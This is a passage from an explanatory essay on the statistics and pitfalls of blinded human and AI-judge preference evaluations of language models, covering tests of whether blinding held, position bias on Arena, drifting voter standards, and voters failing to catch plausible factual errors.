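Models have since been used to grade work on GDPval's tasks as well. OpenAI's own automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and less often on work by capable OpenAI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its main judge to compare a model's work with the professional's, with identities hidden and positions balanced. Gemini and two other judges agreed with each other on 72.3% to 77.2% of verdicts. This doesn't show that they agree with professionals, and the figures aren't directly comparable with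 the experts' own agreement rate of 70.8%, which gives half credit when only one grader declares a tie.

### Testing whether the blinding held

An evaluator can test whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess which answer is human and which is AI after they grade a pair containing one of each. Graders who can't tell the difference should be right about half the time.

Suppose 100 graders each judge a different pair, and 65 guess correctly. The standard error under random guessing is 5 percentage points, so this result is three standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Random guessing would produce 65 or more correct answers only about 0.2% of the time. The 95% interval for the true rate of correct guesses runs from about 55% to 74%.

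A rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65 graders knew the source. If a share k of graders knew it and the rest tossed a coin, the expected share of correct guesses would be

k + (1 − k)/2

Setting this to 0.65 gives k = 0.30, so the result could come from 30 graders who knew and 70 who didn't. When graders see one answer at a time, the chance level may not be 50%. If 70% of the answers come from AI, someone who always guesses "AI" will be right 70% of the time.

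A more serious problem is that graders may guess the source from quality. A grader who believes that people do better work might guess that the better answer is the human one. If the human answer is better in 65 of the 100 pairs, this grader will guess correctly 65 times without recognising the source.

Splitting the guesses by which answer the grader preferred can help. Here are two ways to reach 65 correct guesses when graders prefer the human answer in 65 pairs:

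| How graders guess | Correct when they preferred the human answer | Correct when they preferred the AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| They call the preferred answer human | 65 of 65 | 0 of 35 |
| They use clues unrelated to quality | 42 of 65 | 23 of 35 |

If guesses are better than chance in both columns, the graders have some information about the source beyond their own preference. However, the first row could also arise if graders first guess the source from its style, with 65% accuracy, and then always prefer the answer they think is human. They would prefer the human answer in the 65 pairs where they guessed correctly and the AI answer in the other 35. The table would look the same, but the guess would have determined every grade and the blinding would have failed.

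Asking for the guess first wouldn't solve this, and it might encourage graders to think about authorship while they grade. It would be better to give the true labels to a second, randomly chosen group of graders. If all the unlabelled graders have already worked out the sources, the labels should change very little. In Haverals and Martin's study of literary styles, people chose GPT-4's passages less often when they saw true labels. This suggests many of the unlabelled readers either didn't know which passage was GPT-4's or weren't thinking about it.

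If showing graders the true labels doesn't change their grades, the evaluator can't tell whether the blinding failed or the graders don't care about authorship. Asking blinded graders to guess the source of each answer would help tell these apart. If they can't guess it and the labels have no effect, authorship is probably not influencing the grades much.

People's guesses about whether a human wrote an answer don't always follow their preferences. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, had models write answers to questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, then revised the answers to remove excessive explanation. People preferred the revised AI answers to real ones in 67.4% of comparisons, but more often judged the real answers to be written by humans.

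How well graders recognise AI text probably depends on how much of it they have read. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly researchers and hobbyists who enjoy trying new models, and they may recognise a chatbot's style more easily than the general public does, so a test with one group is a poor guide to how well another would do. It is safer to collect guesses from the actual graders and to report separate results for those who use chatbots often.

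### Which side an answer appears on

It is unclear how much people favour an AI answer because of its position on the screen. The average effect should be easy to measure on a platform that assigns sides at random, because without position bias the left answer should win half of the votes that pick a winner.

In the Arena data that Chen and colleagues used, about 806,000 votes on unchanged models picked a winner. If the votes were independent, the standard error of the left side's share would be about 0.06 percentage points, so even a tiny average bias would be detectable. This calculation assumes that models are assigned to sides at random. Arena's FAQ and policy explain how the platform draws models but not how it assigns them to the left or right. *SlopBench* (2026), which asks visitors which of two texts reads more like low-quality AI writing, states that it randomises the sides.

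Even if the left answer won exactly half the time, some voters could favour the left and others the right, with the two effects cancelling out, as they nearly did when GPT-5.4-mini was the judge. An evaluator can detect such effects among people by showing the same pair in both orders. Each order should go to different people, because someone who sees the pair twice may remember their first choice.

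Measuring position bias takes many graders. Suppose 100 people see answer X on the left and 62 choose it, while another 100 see it on the right and 50 choose it. X's average share is 56%, and moving it to the left seems to add 12 points. But the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so 200 votes on one pair are too few to establish a position bias of this size. Evaluators usually have to combine results from many pairs.

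Assigning answers to the left or right at random is enough for ranking AI systems, unless the bias toward one side is very large. Suppose the left answer wins 55% of comparisons between equally good answers. To get the same precision, an evaluator who assigns sides at random needs about 1% more votes than one who balances them exactly. If the left answer wins 70%, the evaluator needs 19% more votes.

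Chance imbalances in answer order matter little even in a small study. The 18 models in *SlopBench* had between 142 and 181 comparisons each. If a model appeared on the left in 90 of 160 comparisons, a 55% preference for the left would change its win rate by 0.6 percentage points, much less than the standard error of about 4 points.

Balancing the answer order exactly is more useful when each verdict matters. If two people grade every pair and each sees a random order, both will see the same order on about half of the pairs. Showing them opposite orders requires no extra grading and prevents a shared preference for one side from settling the verdict.

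### Fair contests with undetected errors

Hiding the names and randomising the sides keeps either system from gaining votes through its reputation or position. Votes on Arena also seem consistent over time. Among votes in 2024 that picked a winner, Chen and colleagues found no trend in how often the stronger of two unchanged models won. They identified the stronger model from the votes themselves, so this shows that voters were consistent, but not that they were correct.

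Voters' absolute standards were much less steady. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month became harsher over time, so new voters don't explain the whole change. Anonymity can't prevent this, since people can get used to better answers without knowing which model wrote them.

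Anonymity does not help a voter notice that an answer is wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a small fact-check of conversations in which people chose between responses. Of the twelve responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

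Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. *RSI Arena* (2026), another anonymous voting site, included some pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. They were clearly reading the answers, but an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than an invented book title.

Voters can also respond sensibly to visible errors. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. But a matching citation can point to a source that doesn't support the claim, and a voter would have to open the source to find out. In the same analysis, a difference in length was associated with a 21.4-point change in win rate, while the study's measure of differences in content had no significant effect.

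Developers can exploit such preferences without revealing their model's name. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically to do well on the leaderboard, and that version answered simple questions with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

A fair contest can favour the wrong system. Suppose system X is correct and system Y is wrong on each of 100 questions, and voters notice Y's error on 40 of them. On the other 60, they choose the answer that reads better. If each system's answer reads better half the time, X wins 40 + 30 = 70 votes. If Y's answer reads better on 90% of those 60, X wins only 40 + 6 = 46 and loses. Neither result depends on names or positions. For X to win in the second case, voters would have to notice at least 45 of the errors, perhaps by running the code or checking the facts, as Chiang and colleagues' experts did.
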